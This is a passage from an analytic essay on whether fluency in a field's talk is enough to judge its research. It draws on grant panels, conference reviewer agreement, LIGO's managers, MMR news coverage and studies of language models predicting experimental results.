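Panelists who judged work in distant fields for themselves tended to be generous. An English professor would give high marks to exciting-sounding proposals in fields the professor knew nothing about, and then another panelist would immediately say the work wasn't original. Many panelists agreed they were hardest on their own disciplines. One chair said that the more Middle East specialists a panel had, the fewer Middle East proposals got through.

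I think this supports Collins and Evans at least as much as it supports Jones, even though the people catching faults that others missed were those who do that kind of research. The English professor was an experienced researcher, but that experience didn't help the professor recognize that an idea in another field was old. Someone who had spent years talking to people in that field might well have known, because specialists regularly discuss what is new and what is stale.

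The severe judges were not necessarily the accurate ones. The same chair thought specialists were often too tough and said the panel had to find ways to mellow them. Lamont and colleagues suspect that panelists were severe partly because they knew their subject and partly to impress their colleagues, who thought less of people who pushed their own field. There were exceptions. One social scientist calculated his average scores, found that he had marked anthropology and history lower than the other social sciences, and admitted it to the panel. Other panelists described the two philosophers as very eager to see philosophy among the winners. Jones still seems right about the direction of the bias.

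When outsiders had no technical grounds for a preference, they often relied on taste. An anthropologist supported a proposal on songbirds, explaining that she had just come back from a trip where she watched them. An English scholar who liked a proposal on sport had been an elite tennis player in high school. (Lamont and colleagues changed details like these to protect people's identities.) A political scientist on one panel thought this was partly unavoidable because, while the quality of a theory or research design is a matter for experts, choosing which topics are important is not objective in the same way.

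Fluency may help people judge importance more than correctness, since someone who has spent time among specialists has at least learned which questions they consider open and why. Panelists without that background had to rely on their own interests, and did so fairly openly. Lamont and colleagues found that panelists considered this compatible with fairness, because an outsider's taste, unlike a specialist's, doesn't look like self-interest.

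Almost all the panelists believed they had identified the best proposals. We can't check this from the interviews, because they cover the deliberations and not what the winners and losers went on to produce. Lamont says she is agnostic about whether peer review as a whole is fair. *Rate Your Professors*, n+1's review of her book, adds that what professors say about judging may differ from what they do. English scholars told Lamont that their discipline had no set terms of agreement, yet one of them said he and his colleagues invariably agreed when grading students' work. Lamont and colleagues did observe a few panels, and say that what they saw confirmed the interviews. They had also hoped to compare the mixed panels with single-discipline panels at the National Science Foundation, but the agency's lawyers refused access, citing the Privacy Act.

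### Philosophy as a problem discipline

Philosophy strained these arrangements the most. *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers* (Harry, 2009), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quotes an interview in which Lamont said program officers define philosophy as a "problem discipline". She said philosophers do not believe non-philosophers are qualified to evaluate their work, and consider their own discipline more demanding than others. The other panelists were often frustrated with them, and discounted what they said as "misplaced intellectual superiority".

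The other panelists also found the philosophy proposals hard to follow. n+1 repeats a geographer's comment that they were "absolutely unintelligible" and an English scholar's admission that she still didn't understand one after much explanation. Lamont (2009), in *Disciplinary pecking order, what defines theory, what is a philosopher*, recalls that program officers had to remind panelists to "be kind" to the field. She also reports that panelists singled out philosophers for being unable to explain why their research was significant, but thought historians excelled at this.

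Even if non-philosophers can't judge philosophy, the panelists could have followed the rule of deference and left the decision to the philosopher in the room, as the anthropologist did. But people defer only to specialists they trust, and many of these panelists seem to have thought the philosophers were protecting their own field. Philosophers also regard dispute as a normal part of their work, and another philosopher might well have disagreed, so even a trusting outsider would learn less from one philosopher's praise than from one historian's.

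A program officer told the researchers that philosophy proposals tend to receive few awards. This is partly because philosophy is a small field with fewer applicants, so the number of awards is poor evidence that panels misjudged the proposals.

Lamont suggested that the trouble might come from having panels made up of humanists and social scientists. Several philosophers who replied to her post liked this explanation. One said many of his colleagues were more comfortable talking to psychologists and neuroscientists than to historians. Another, Chris Bertram, thought humanities scholars wanted theory that would give them an angle for their next papers. He thought they could easily take one from Slavoj Žižek, as people in film studies do, but that taking one from an analytic philosopher such as Saul Kripke was "hard to impossible".

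The interviewees include a biologist, a geographer and two musicologists, but no psychologists or linguists, so an outsider who finds a philosophy proposal unintelligible may be the wrong outsider to ask. None of these panelists had spent ten years among philosophers, as Collins had among physicists, so their difficulties don't tell us how well a fluent non-philosopher would judge philosophy. Philosophers who think nobody else is qualified to judge their field may never have met a fluent outsider.

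Harry, a philosopher, made the opposite complaint in the discussion under Lamont's post. He had read many humanities proposals that made ethical claims, and very often saw flaws in their arguments that the applicants would have avoided by consulting work in ethics. He declined to name any examples, so nobody can check his claim. But if he is right, disciplinary sovereignty can silence the only panelist able to spot a philosophical mistake in a history or literature proposal.

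### How often qualified reviewers agree

Specialists disagree with each other about papers, so a fluent outsider who disagrees with a specialist is not necessarily mistaken. Mallard and colleagues summarise earlier research as finding that consensus among reviewers is the exception. They quote Cole, Cole and Simon, who studied grant review in 1981 and speculated that most of the disagreement probably reflects "real and legitimate differences of opinion among experts" about what good science is.

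In 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, measured how often reviewers disagree by sending about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The two committees reached different decisions on 23% of these papers. If the organisers had rerun the review, about half of the accepted papers would have been different ones.

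An agreement rate of 77% sounds high, but most submissions to such a conference are rejected, so two committees would often agree by chance. Together, the two results imply that each committee accepted roughly 23% of the papers. If both had chosen that share at random, they would have disagreed on about 2 × 0.23 × 0.77, or 35%, of the papers. The real committees disagreed on 23%. They agreed fairly well on which papers to reject, but much less on which to accept. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it only about 15% of the time, but when one accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

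Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited an earlier experiment of the same kind, from 2014, and compared the reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had collected seven years later. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of importance, since they partly follow fashion, but this is one of the few times anyone has checked reviewers' verdicts against later outcomes.

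Such conference reviewers are mostly researchers in the field, with both fluency and experience of doing the work, yet they often disagree about which papers to accept. If a committee of fluent non-researchers differed from the specialists on 23% of the same papers, it would agree with them as often as a second committee of specialists does. Specialists' own disagreement excuses such differences in verdicts on new work, but it doesn't excuse Collins's mistake about gravity gradients, because the physicists agreed on that question.

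## Project managers and science journalists

Unlike most peer reviewers, a project manager may have no research experience in or near the field, and a journalist may never have done research at all. Both groups might therefore be better evidence than reviewers of how well people can judge research when they are fluent in a field's talk but have not practiced it.

### Particle physicists in charge of other people's instruments

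Gary Sanders trained as a particle physicist and worked in that field for more than twenty years. In 1994 he became project manager of LIGO. Ten years later he moved to the Thirty Meter Telescope, a billion-dollar project that he managed until the beginning of 2021, according to Caltech's *Gary Sanders Retires from Managing Thirty Meter Telescope*.

Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, note that directors of large new projects have to make technical decisions about sciences to which they have never contributed research, and that the scientists who do contribute must accept and respect those decisions. They interview two directors about how this seemingly impossible job gets done, and conclude that managers succeed by combining interactional expertise with referred expertise, which is experience of one kind of work applied to another. The interviews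 show how directors explain their own success, but not how much of it came from fluency, especially without any directors who failed for comparison.

In 2000, Collins argued with Barry Barish about a decision of this kind, to go ahead with LIGO's large detectors. Barish was also a newcomer to the field. He and Sanders had been building a particle detector for the Superconducting Super Collider until Congress cancelled the collider in 1993. The next year he became LIGO's director and brought Sanders in. Collins had studied gravitational-wave physics since 1972, so he had known the field for more than twenty years longer than Barish.

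If talk were all that mattered, we might have expected Collins to win the argument. Barish had worked full-time on LIGO for six years and had spent his career building instruments. He may have learned his distinction between fundamental and technical noise from his new colleagues, but it also sounds like something a person learns by building any kind of detector. We can't tell from the transcript which it was.

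In an oral history for Caltech's archives, *Gary H. Sanders* (Cohen, 1998), Sanders described what he had learned before LIGO. In high school, he and a few other students came in at six in the morning to build a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. They wound the magnet coils and stacked lead bricks for shielding. As a doctoral student, he spent about three years in Hamburg with a group of fifteen that met three times a day, seven days a week, and he said he learned there to plan very carefully and check everything. These habits would be useful on almost any large instrument, and he didn't acquire them by talking to astronomers or gravitational-wave physicists.

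Research experience isn't sufficient either. CERN Courier quotes Sanders as saying that managing large facilities takes skills "not usually found in the repertoire of research scientists". But Eggleton (2018) reports that very large science projects generally take their managers from within the discipline and seldom appoint professional managers with no scientific training. Sanders is a better test than most because he changed fields twice, but he was still a physicist working with physicists. A manager who had sat in LIGO's meetings for ten years but had never done science would be a much better test.

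### Two experiments that seemed dull

Practice did not make Sanders or Barish a reliable judge of which experiments were promising. After Sanders finished his doctorate, his supervisor, Samuel Ting, invited him to join a new experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory that extended their work in Hamburg. Sanders turned it down as "just the same old thing", but the experiment won Ting a share of the 1976 Nobel Prize. Cohen brought up in the interview that Barish had left a line of work at the Stanford accelerator because it bored him, and that work won a Nobel Prize too.

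Sanders said there was some serendipity in Ting's result, so he wasn't convinced that his judgment had been wrong. He may be right, because a sensible judgment can still have a bad outcome. But both men had been doing the kind of physics they were judging. If Collins had called those experiments boring, we would probably have blamed his lack of practice.

### Why it matters how managers succeed

Collins and Evans write that interactional expertise was soon understood to be one of the main resources of technical managers. They add in the same paper that it is unclear whether managers are interactional-only experts or "contributory experts using referred expertise", and that the distinction "does not seem to matter very much". Collins and colleagues then leave managers out of their discussion of reviewers and committee members, calling managers a more complicated case.

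However, a manager draws on several abilities at once. Suppose a former particle physicist has to choose between two ways of making a telescope's mirror. Following the specialists' argument takes fluency in telescope design. The manager may also know from building particle detectors how often a supplier's first thousand parts are worse than the samples, and can apply this to mirrors after learning enough about them. The manager may also have seen enough scientists promote their own designs to discount some of what each side claims. Collins and colleagues hold that this last skill needs no technical understanding of the new field. Managing accounts and schedules does not need it either.

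Which ability contributes most to a manager's success matters a great deal for whether fluency is enough to judge research, though it may not matter to someone interested in how organisations coordinate their work. If Sanders chose well because he had spent twenty years building detectors, his success is evidence that practice is valuable, and he only used conversation to apply what he had learned.

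Comparing managers who were equally fluent but differed in research experience would help separate the two explanations, but would be hard to arrange. Collins and colleagues say that people with fluency alone could in principle contribute to a specialist committee much as other technical experts do, but rarely get the chance, because institutions want decisions made by people who are accountable for them.

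### Reporters between sources and readers

Many reporters lack the experience that makes the case of managers hard to interpret. From the start, Collins and Evans counted "high level journalists", along with sociologists like Collins, among the people who learn a field entirely through its language.

Zvi Reich, who heads the communication department at Ben-Gurion University, thought their scheme too exclusive. As he describes it in *Journalism as Bipolar Interactional Expertise* (2012), it allows only a small elite of experienced reporters on particular beats to master the language and judgment of their sources. Reich suggests that experienced journalists develop interactional expertise to different degrees. He calls this expertise bipolar because a reporter must be able to deal with the audience as well as the sources.

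It is hard to tell from a reporter's stories how well the reporter judges research, because a good reporter has to consider a study's importance to readers as well as its importance to researchers. A health reporter may think a study is weak and still write about it because readers are worried, or may leave out a sound one because nobody outside the field would care.

Reich and Barnoy looked for more direct evidence in *Disagreements as a form of knowledge*, which studies how reporters deal with everyday conflicts between sources over facts. They call these conflicts an ultimate test of journalists' knowledge, because reporters whose sources contradict each other have to work out what is true for themselves. This is a harder test than conversation, in which a reporter can sound well informed by repeating what the last source said, but scoring it requires someone who knows which source was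 right.

*What is beat expertise?* (2025), an exploratory study, introduces another method, News Sorting, in which journalists rank a sample of their own recent publications. This should reveal something about what they value in a story, but a reporter could rank stories very well and be a poor judge of the research behind them. The method would be more useful here if researchers asked science reporters to rank the studies they had covered by how likely the findings were to hold up, then compared their rankings with the replication results.

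Much advice to journalists concerns how to choose experts. A Reuters Institute (2026) paper has a chapter called "You're gonna have to trust somebody", which gives rules of thumb for when to trust others and criteria for selecting experts. The members of Lamont's fellowship panels also had to decide whom to believe, but they could question a specialist in the room for as long as they liked. A reporter choosing between two strangers on the telephone has less information to judge by.

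### Reporting on MMR and autism

The scare over the MMR vaccine began in Britain in 1998 with a paper in *The Lancet* about twelve children. The journal retracted it in 2010. Reporters could not have dismissed the paper by looking at where it appeared, as physicists did with John Clapham's attack on LIGO, because *The Lancet* is one of the most respected journals in medicine.

Collins and Evans argue that the parents who blamed the vaccine could not tell whether a persuasively written paper deserved attention or whether to ignore it as cranky or "past its sell-by date". They say that the journalists who reinforced the parents' beliefs also lacked interactional expertise in vaccine safety. On this account, a reporter could have known the names, the terms and the arguments on both sides without knowing how vaccine researchers regarded the papers. Similarly, readers could not tell from the journals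 that physicists had ignored Joseph Weber's 1996 paper.

Collins and Evans did not analyse the coverage, however, and ignorance is only one possible reason for it. Collins offers another in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), where he complains that journalists now think every scientific story has to be balanced. A reporter who follows that rule will quote both sides even when one has almost no support among researchers. A reporter who believed that researchers were divided might therefore write the same article as one who knew that they weren't. Privately asking reporters what they thought most vaccine researchers believed would have shown which kind they were.

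Some of the disagreement was about whether a possible link between the MMR vaccine and autism was worth researching further. The sociologist Brian Wynne argued that the parents were right to demand more research. Collins and Evans object that research money is scarce, and that there was no more evidence of MMR causing autism than of anything else causing it. A reporter could side with Wynne without being wrong about what the existing studies had found.

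Where reporters did misjudge the papers, we could say that their interactional expertise failed them or, with Collins and Evans, that they lacked it. I think most of them probably lacked it, because interviewing researchers for a few articles is very different from Collins's ten years of conferences. Martin Weinel, in his study of President Mbeki and the drug AZT (among the papers listed by Cardiff University), calls what a person learns from reading the papers alone "primary source knowledge" and argues that it is not enough for technical decisions. But if every bad judgment by an apparently fluent person proves that the person wasn't really fluent, no case could count against the thesis.

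### Testing for fluency before the mistake

Collins and Evans ask for a non-circular definition of interactional expertise, meaning that holding a strong and engaging view about a science must not be enough to qualify someone. A definition is also circular if making a bad judgment is enough to disqualify someone. The four checks they propose on a claim to interactional expertise differ in how well they avoid this second problem.

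| Check | How it would apply to an MMR reporter | Independent of the reporter's view of MMR? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing an imitation game, or being able to in principle | The reporter answers questions as a vaccine-safety researcher would | Yes, if someone actually runs the game and leaves out the disputed link |
| Time spent in the talk of the core researchers | Someone counts the years and the contacts | Yes |
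| Whether the definition ever excludes anyone, with MMR as a test case | The definition must keep out typical MMR parents | No, because the case helps to set the definition |
| Knowing without explanation which publications are credible | The reporter sorts papers into those the field takes seriously and those it ignores | Only if the papers concern a different question |

The last check causes most of the problems. If interactional expertise includes knowing which papers a field has discounted, a reporter who doesn't know that the MMR papers were discounted lacks it by definition. That is a reasonable way to use the term, but it means we can't use the case to learn whether fluent people judge well.

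To get evidence from a case like this, researchers would have to measure fluency first. They could record how much time each health reporter had spent among vaccine researchers, run an imitation game, and have the reporters sort papers on an unrelated vaccine. They would need to set a pass mark in advance, because Collins and Evans accept that interactional expertise comes in degrees, and without a fixed mark a defender could say that a mistaken reporter needed a little more of it. They would then ask the reporters about the disputed papers. If those who had passed were wrong about as often as those who had failed, fluency would not have helped, and nobody could reply that the first group had never been fluent. The test would have to use a dispute that is still open, since everybody knows how the MMR dispute was resolved.

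Collins's own mistake about gravity gradients is close to the kind of case this test would look for, because the specialists' marks in 2015 are independent evidence that he was fluent. A defender of the thesis could say, as Collins does, that he made the mistake because he had fallen out of touch. But counterexamples can still count against the thesis as long as somebody measures fluency separately.

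### Activists, journalists and administrators under one label

Selinger and Mix complained that Collins puts very different people on the same level, and the examples of managers and reporters give that complaint some support. Collins, Sanders and a typical health reporter differ in how they learned about a field, what they had done before and what they want from it. Selinger and Mix thought the concept of interactional expertise would be more valuable if Collins defined it more rigorously.

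Selinger and Mix also suggested that interactional experts might be especially skilled at talking about other people's expertise and translating between communities. Collins and Evans consider this reasonable to study, but say it concerns the social role of such people and should not be confused with the basic idea that a person can learn to understand a practice through its language. They add that people have different degrees of interactional expertise, depending on how deeply they have been immersed in the talk. On this view, a journalist and an administrator can both be interactional experts without being equally expert, just as two people can both speak French without speaking it equally well.

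I think the reply successfully defends the definition. Replacing it with job titles would be worse, since Collins and Evans credit some activists with interactional expertise, notably the AIDS patients and campaigners who influenced how researchers tested treatments, and deny it to the MMR campaigners. (Steven Epstein, who studied the AIDS activists, thinks this expertise contributed less to their success than Collins and Evans claim.) Lekelia Jenkins compared four people who helped in different ways to reduce the number of dolphins killed by the American tuna fishery. She found that formal credentials did not reliably show who had the expertise the problem required.

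The reply is less useful to an editor or funder deciding whose judgment to rely on. Two people may be equally fluent even though only one has spent years learning when their own judgments were wrong.

### Finding out about mistakes

A manager who chooses a bad component usually finds out, because the part arrives late, costs more than planned or fails the engineers' tests. Other people on the project also know who chose it. Outsiders check managers' work too. The National Science Board, which oversees LIGO's main funder, reviewed the project in autumn 1994, only months after Barish and Sanders had taken over. Staff can also show what they think of new managers by leaving, and many LIGO scientists did leave, though they may have had other reasons.

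This feedback is much better for engineering choices than for larger judgments about research. When Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, Sanders learned little about whether he had designed his detector well. LIGO made its first detection eleven years after he left for the telescope. The telescope's location was still uncertain when he retired, so its delays did not measure his technical decisions, and no observation had yet shown whether they were right.

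Reporters also get quick feedback, but mostly on things other than whether the study was sound. Editors and readers react to whether a story is clear and interesting, and scientists complain if they are misquoted. A story that takes a discredited paper seriously may even be popular, and the people harmed are the readers who act on it. If a reporter ignores an important paper, probably nothing happens. *The Lancet* took twelve years to retract the MMR paper, long enough for many of the reporters who had covered it to have changed beats.

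Reporters can do better on questions where they are able to check their own work. Collins and colleagues give the example of journalists who discovered that the tobacco and oil industries were paying certain scientists, which was a good reason to discount what those scientists published. A reporter doesn't need to understand epidemiology to find out who paid whom. Payments leave records, and a company or scientist who is wrongly accused is likely to object at once.

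## Judging experiments from their written description

One way to test people's judgment of a proposed experiment is to run it and compare the result with their predictions. This is a clearer check than a manager's choice of component or a reporter's story. It is also fairly quick in machine learning, where an experiment may take days or weeks. Since 2024, researchers have scored both experts and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, this way.

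### Expert ratings before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid other researchers to carry out 43 research proposals that expert readers had already scored. The proposals described new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as social bias, factual accuracy and mathematics. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language) wrote 19 of them, and a program built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24.

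Each of the 43 researchers named some preferred topics and was randomly assigned a proposal on one of them. They had three months to carry it out and could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether each idea had come from a person or a program. The table shows the average scores, out of 10, before and after the work.

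| Score | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, after the work | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas did. Their final scores were also lower than those of the human ideas, but with only 43 projects the difference could be due to chance. The study therefore gives good evidence that readers had overrated the AI proposals relative to the human ones, and much weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

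Readers may have misjudged individual human ideas even though the average scores stayed steady, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Si and colleagues found that a project's scores before and after the work were mostly only weakly correlated. Among the 24 AI ideas, the proposals that readers found most exciting even tended to produce less exciting papers, so a funder might have done better choosing among them at random than by excitement.

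### What the proposals left out

Leaving out the six AI projects with the most damaging changes did not affect the main result, which counts against one possible explanation, that the researchers spoiled the AI ideas while carrying them out. They made about three changes per project, nearly all to experimental details, and the number was similar for human and AI ideas. The six proposals had called for people to evaluate the results, which was too slow or expensive. One proposed asking native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and an early reader had thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer then complained that it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved.

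A more important reason is that the first readers had to guess whether each method would work. One of them wrote that a proposal for reducing bias was "pretty hard to predict" and might not lead to a paper at all. Reviewers who judged the finished work could see, for instance, that an elaborate method for making a model more empathetic did little better than a basic prompt for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and methods that needed a lot of computation or might not generalise. The first readers had almost entirely overlooked these problems.

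A careful reader of the proposal alone could perhaps have asked about costs or comparisons, but could not have known the size of an improvement that no one had yet measured. A reviewer can judge only the promise of a proposal, but can also check whether the evidence supports the claims once the project is finished.

The first readers were NLP researchers, so a lack of practice doesn't explain their mistakes. The written proposals were partly responsible. The study didn't directly compare people who do research with people who can only talk about it fluently, because none of the latter took part. But it does show that a proposal can read like good research and still mislead researchers in its field.

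### Better predictions from systems that had only read

Other studies suggest that text contains more information about results than practising researchers use. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists rewrote 200 abstracts so that each reported a different but coherent result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions. Test-takers had to pick the original abstract over the altered one.

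The 171 neuroscientists who took the test were right 63.4% of the time, and the language models averaged 81.4%. Human accuracy rose to only 66.2% when counting just the answers from people in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on an item. The models did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so they were also using the background and methods.

Picking a real abstract over an altered one is easier than judging a proposal, because both possible results are already written down. The models also didn't have to explain anything. Luo and colleagues measured how well each trained model predicted the text of each version and counted the better-predicted version as its choice. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text excelled at the same test, so what the models learned need not resemble a neuroscientist's understanding.

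Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from machine learning papers, described each without its results, and asked which had won on more benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare methods. They further trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs with known winners and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. The resulting system picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

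They also gave 45 difficult NLP pairs to 25 NLP researchers, most of whom had published on the topic they were assigned. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. The majority's choice was right on 22 pairs and the system's on 29. Even picking the best person on each topic after seeing the scores gave only 27 correct answers.

The researchers did no better than chance, and they hardly agreed with each other. An individual's answer matched the majority 75% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this with agreement between conference reviewers, but each person's own vote counts towards the majority, which inflates the figure. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, so the researchers seem to have had very little shared insight into these pairs. They also tended to favour mathematically complex ideas that turned out not to work.

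A difference of seven pairs is small, and nine minutes is a short time to think about a research idea. The system also predicted the results of 33 unpublished comparisons from the projects Si and colleagues had paid people to carry out. It got 21 right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

Later studies support the finding that models can predict results, but add little about whether they do it better than people. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on similar pairs. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. However, the main test used published results that could have been in the models' original training data.

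Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, avoided this problem by running new experiments. They gave five models a working program, its score and a proposed change, and asked for the new score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions shared about half their variation with the actual changes (R² = 0.49), and it underestimated large effects. Half the changes were attempts to make the program worse, which may have made the direction easier to guess. Neither study tested researchers on the same questions.

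### Learning from known outcomes

GPT-4.1 could already discuss machine learning fluently before its extra training, but with the same tool for finding papers, it was right on only about 52% of the pairs of ideas. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, which is slightly unfair because they counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the ideas. Even so, the model improved by 25 percentage points after training on thousands of ideas with known outcomes.

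The model became a good predictor by practising prediction and finding out which answers were right, so fluency in the field's language was not enough. Fluency may have been necessary for that practice to help, since an older and weaker model gained much less from the same training.

The result is equally hard to reconcile with the view that judgment comes from doing research. The 25 researchers had published an average of nearly 19 papers each, but this did not help them on the 45 pairs. Researchers usually learn the results of only a few of their own experiments each year, and may not remember what they expected. Someone like Collins could write down a guess about every experiment that colleagues discussed and later check the result. Nobody seems to have tried training fluent outsiders this way, although it would be inexpensive and would test whether their judgment is limited by a lack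 of practice or a lack of feedback.

Collins doubts that language models have interactional expertise. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), he and Thorne argue that scientists use collective tacit knowledge to decide which papers to take seriously. They say this knowledge forms in spoken conversation within small, closed groups, which language models cannot currently reach. If they are right, the models succeeded without interactional expertise, so that success can't vindicate it. The models' success would instead show that published text contains useful information about results, which the researchers had not learned to use through either conversation or practice.

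### Whether predicting results is research judgment

Correctly predicting that a method will work helps in judging whether it is promising, but it doesn't show that the result would matter. Luo and colleagues point out that a confidently predicted result might be only an incremental advance, while one that contradicts the prediction might be a breakthrough. A funder who supported only the experiments most confidently predicted to succeed would therefore get many successes but learn rather little from them.

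Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, studied how well language models choose which experiments to run. The models read seven recent NLP papers, proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, and ranked them. Another program attempted all of them, and other models assessed the results. The experiments ranked first matched the assessors' favourites more often than a random choice would, but Kanke could not show that the rankings were better than taking whichever experiment a model had written first. Since the assessors were also language models, we don't know whether researchers would have valued the same results.

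Good judges also need to know when a description doesn't contain enough information. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave models and human experts 405 questions that asked them to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%, and the experts' was about 20%. But the experts were better at telling which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the results.

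The models in this test are now several versions old, and newer ones may be better at recognising their limits. Referees need this ability too, because an editor can make good use of a referee who is usually wrong but reliably says when he or she can't tell. Collins was confident about gravity gradients when he was wrong, but we can't tell from one example whether fluent outsiders are generally less aware of their limits than researchers are.

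*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated directing experiments from carrying them out. A model or a human expert described each experiment in words, a second AI system wrote and ran the code, and the model or expert then used the results to choose the next experiment. To reach a given result, Claude Opus 5.5 needed, on average, the equivalent of less than half the computing time used by the best human expert on each task, though the uncertainty is wide. In a separate comparison, having one model do both jobs made no measurable difference. This suggests that someone can direct experiments of this kind well without writing or running the code, at least when results come back quickly and progress is easy to score.

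The same study found a weakness closer to the worry about outsiders. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn examined, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The experts' caution may come from having been fooled by lucky results. A colleague could also explain the rule in a few minutes, though remembering to apply it is probably a separate skill.

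### Two papers rejected by people who had worked on the question

In most of these prediction studies, someone else had already chosen the question and a way to score the answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed much of that help in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and work on a task over many steps. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed what it wrote.

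One question was about the personas, or characters, that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model for analysing tables was trained on. The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. A second agent, built on a different model, had many of the same problems with the question about tables.

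David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. He called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers found the papers very hard to read.

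A fluent outsider could probably have seen several of these faults. Someone who has never built a detector can recognise that generalising from a few failures is a mistake in reasoning. Nguyen also thought the paper added little to earlier work, and a fluent outsider might well have known that. Kirgis and colleagues had supplied the agents with AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections. One called the chosen traits "the friendliest possible case", and another wrote that six failed statistics did not rule out an advantage.

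The AI reviewers differed from the human ones mainly in how much weight they gave to each fault. They listed serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The agents' own reviewer usually recommended a weak rejection when the human experts thought the paper should clearly be rejected, and an outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. A fluent person might do better, since researchers often talk about why a paper failed, but it is easier to know what people object to than to know which objection is serious enough to reject a particular paper.

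The original researchers had also spent months on the same questions, which gave them knowledge they would have been less likely to get from conversation. They recognised the agents' first ideas as similar to their own early approaches, and had reason to know whether an early failure justified giving up. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within about ten hours. An outsider reading the finished papers could criticise the evidence for the negative results, but would find it harder to judge what a more persistent researcher might have found.

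The reviews are not a neutral standard, however. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Some leading members of the team had also said publicly that AI is unlikely to start improving itself rapidly soon. And because both papers were poor, we can't tell whether the AI reviewers could recognise a good one. A much better test would be to ask fluent non-researchers to review a mixture of good and bad papers on such questions, without telling them who wrote each one. It would show whether they notice the same faults as researchers and know which ones matter.

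Each of these tests depends on someone eventually running an experiment. Much of philosophy has no comparable stage, and neither does conceptual alignment research, the part of AI safety research that rests mainly on argument. Critics can find a flaw in an argument and its author can repair it, but nobody can spend a hundred hours running the argument as an experiment and then compare the result with the first readers' opinions.

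## Whether talking and doing come apart in philosophy

A person can be fluent in the language of gravitational-wave physics and still be unable to build a detector. Philosophers have no detectors to build. They contribute mostly by arguing with each other in speech and print, so it may seem that nobody could talk as they do without also doing what they do. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's language without the ability to do the field's work.
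2. Philosophers' work is arguing.
3. Philosophers argue in language.
4. Someone fully fluent in their language can therefore already do their work.

We can call this the closure argument, because it would close the gap between talking and doing in philosophy. If it is right, the field has no interactional-only experts, and an editor has no reason to prefer a philosopher's judgment to a fluent outsider's.

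Some of Collins's writing supports the view that talking and doing are not separate in philosophy. Collins and Evans ask readers to understand "language" as something like linguistic practice, and Collins later wrote that becoming fluent in a language is itself acquiring a practice. When Collins draws a field of research, he gives each specialist a hammer and anvil to stand for practical work, and joins the specialists with wavy lines that stand for talk. The fluent outsider has the wavy lines but no hammer. In philosophy, it is hard to say what practical work the hammer would stand for.

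Collins also holds that people who only talked could never develop a specialist language, because they would have no practice to describe. Yet philosophers have developed a large technical vocabulary while doing little besides reading, writing and talking. Either Collins is wrong, or some of philosophers' talk is itself the practice. The second seems more likely, and it supports the premise that philosophers' work is arguing.

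### What Collins and his critics say about philosophy

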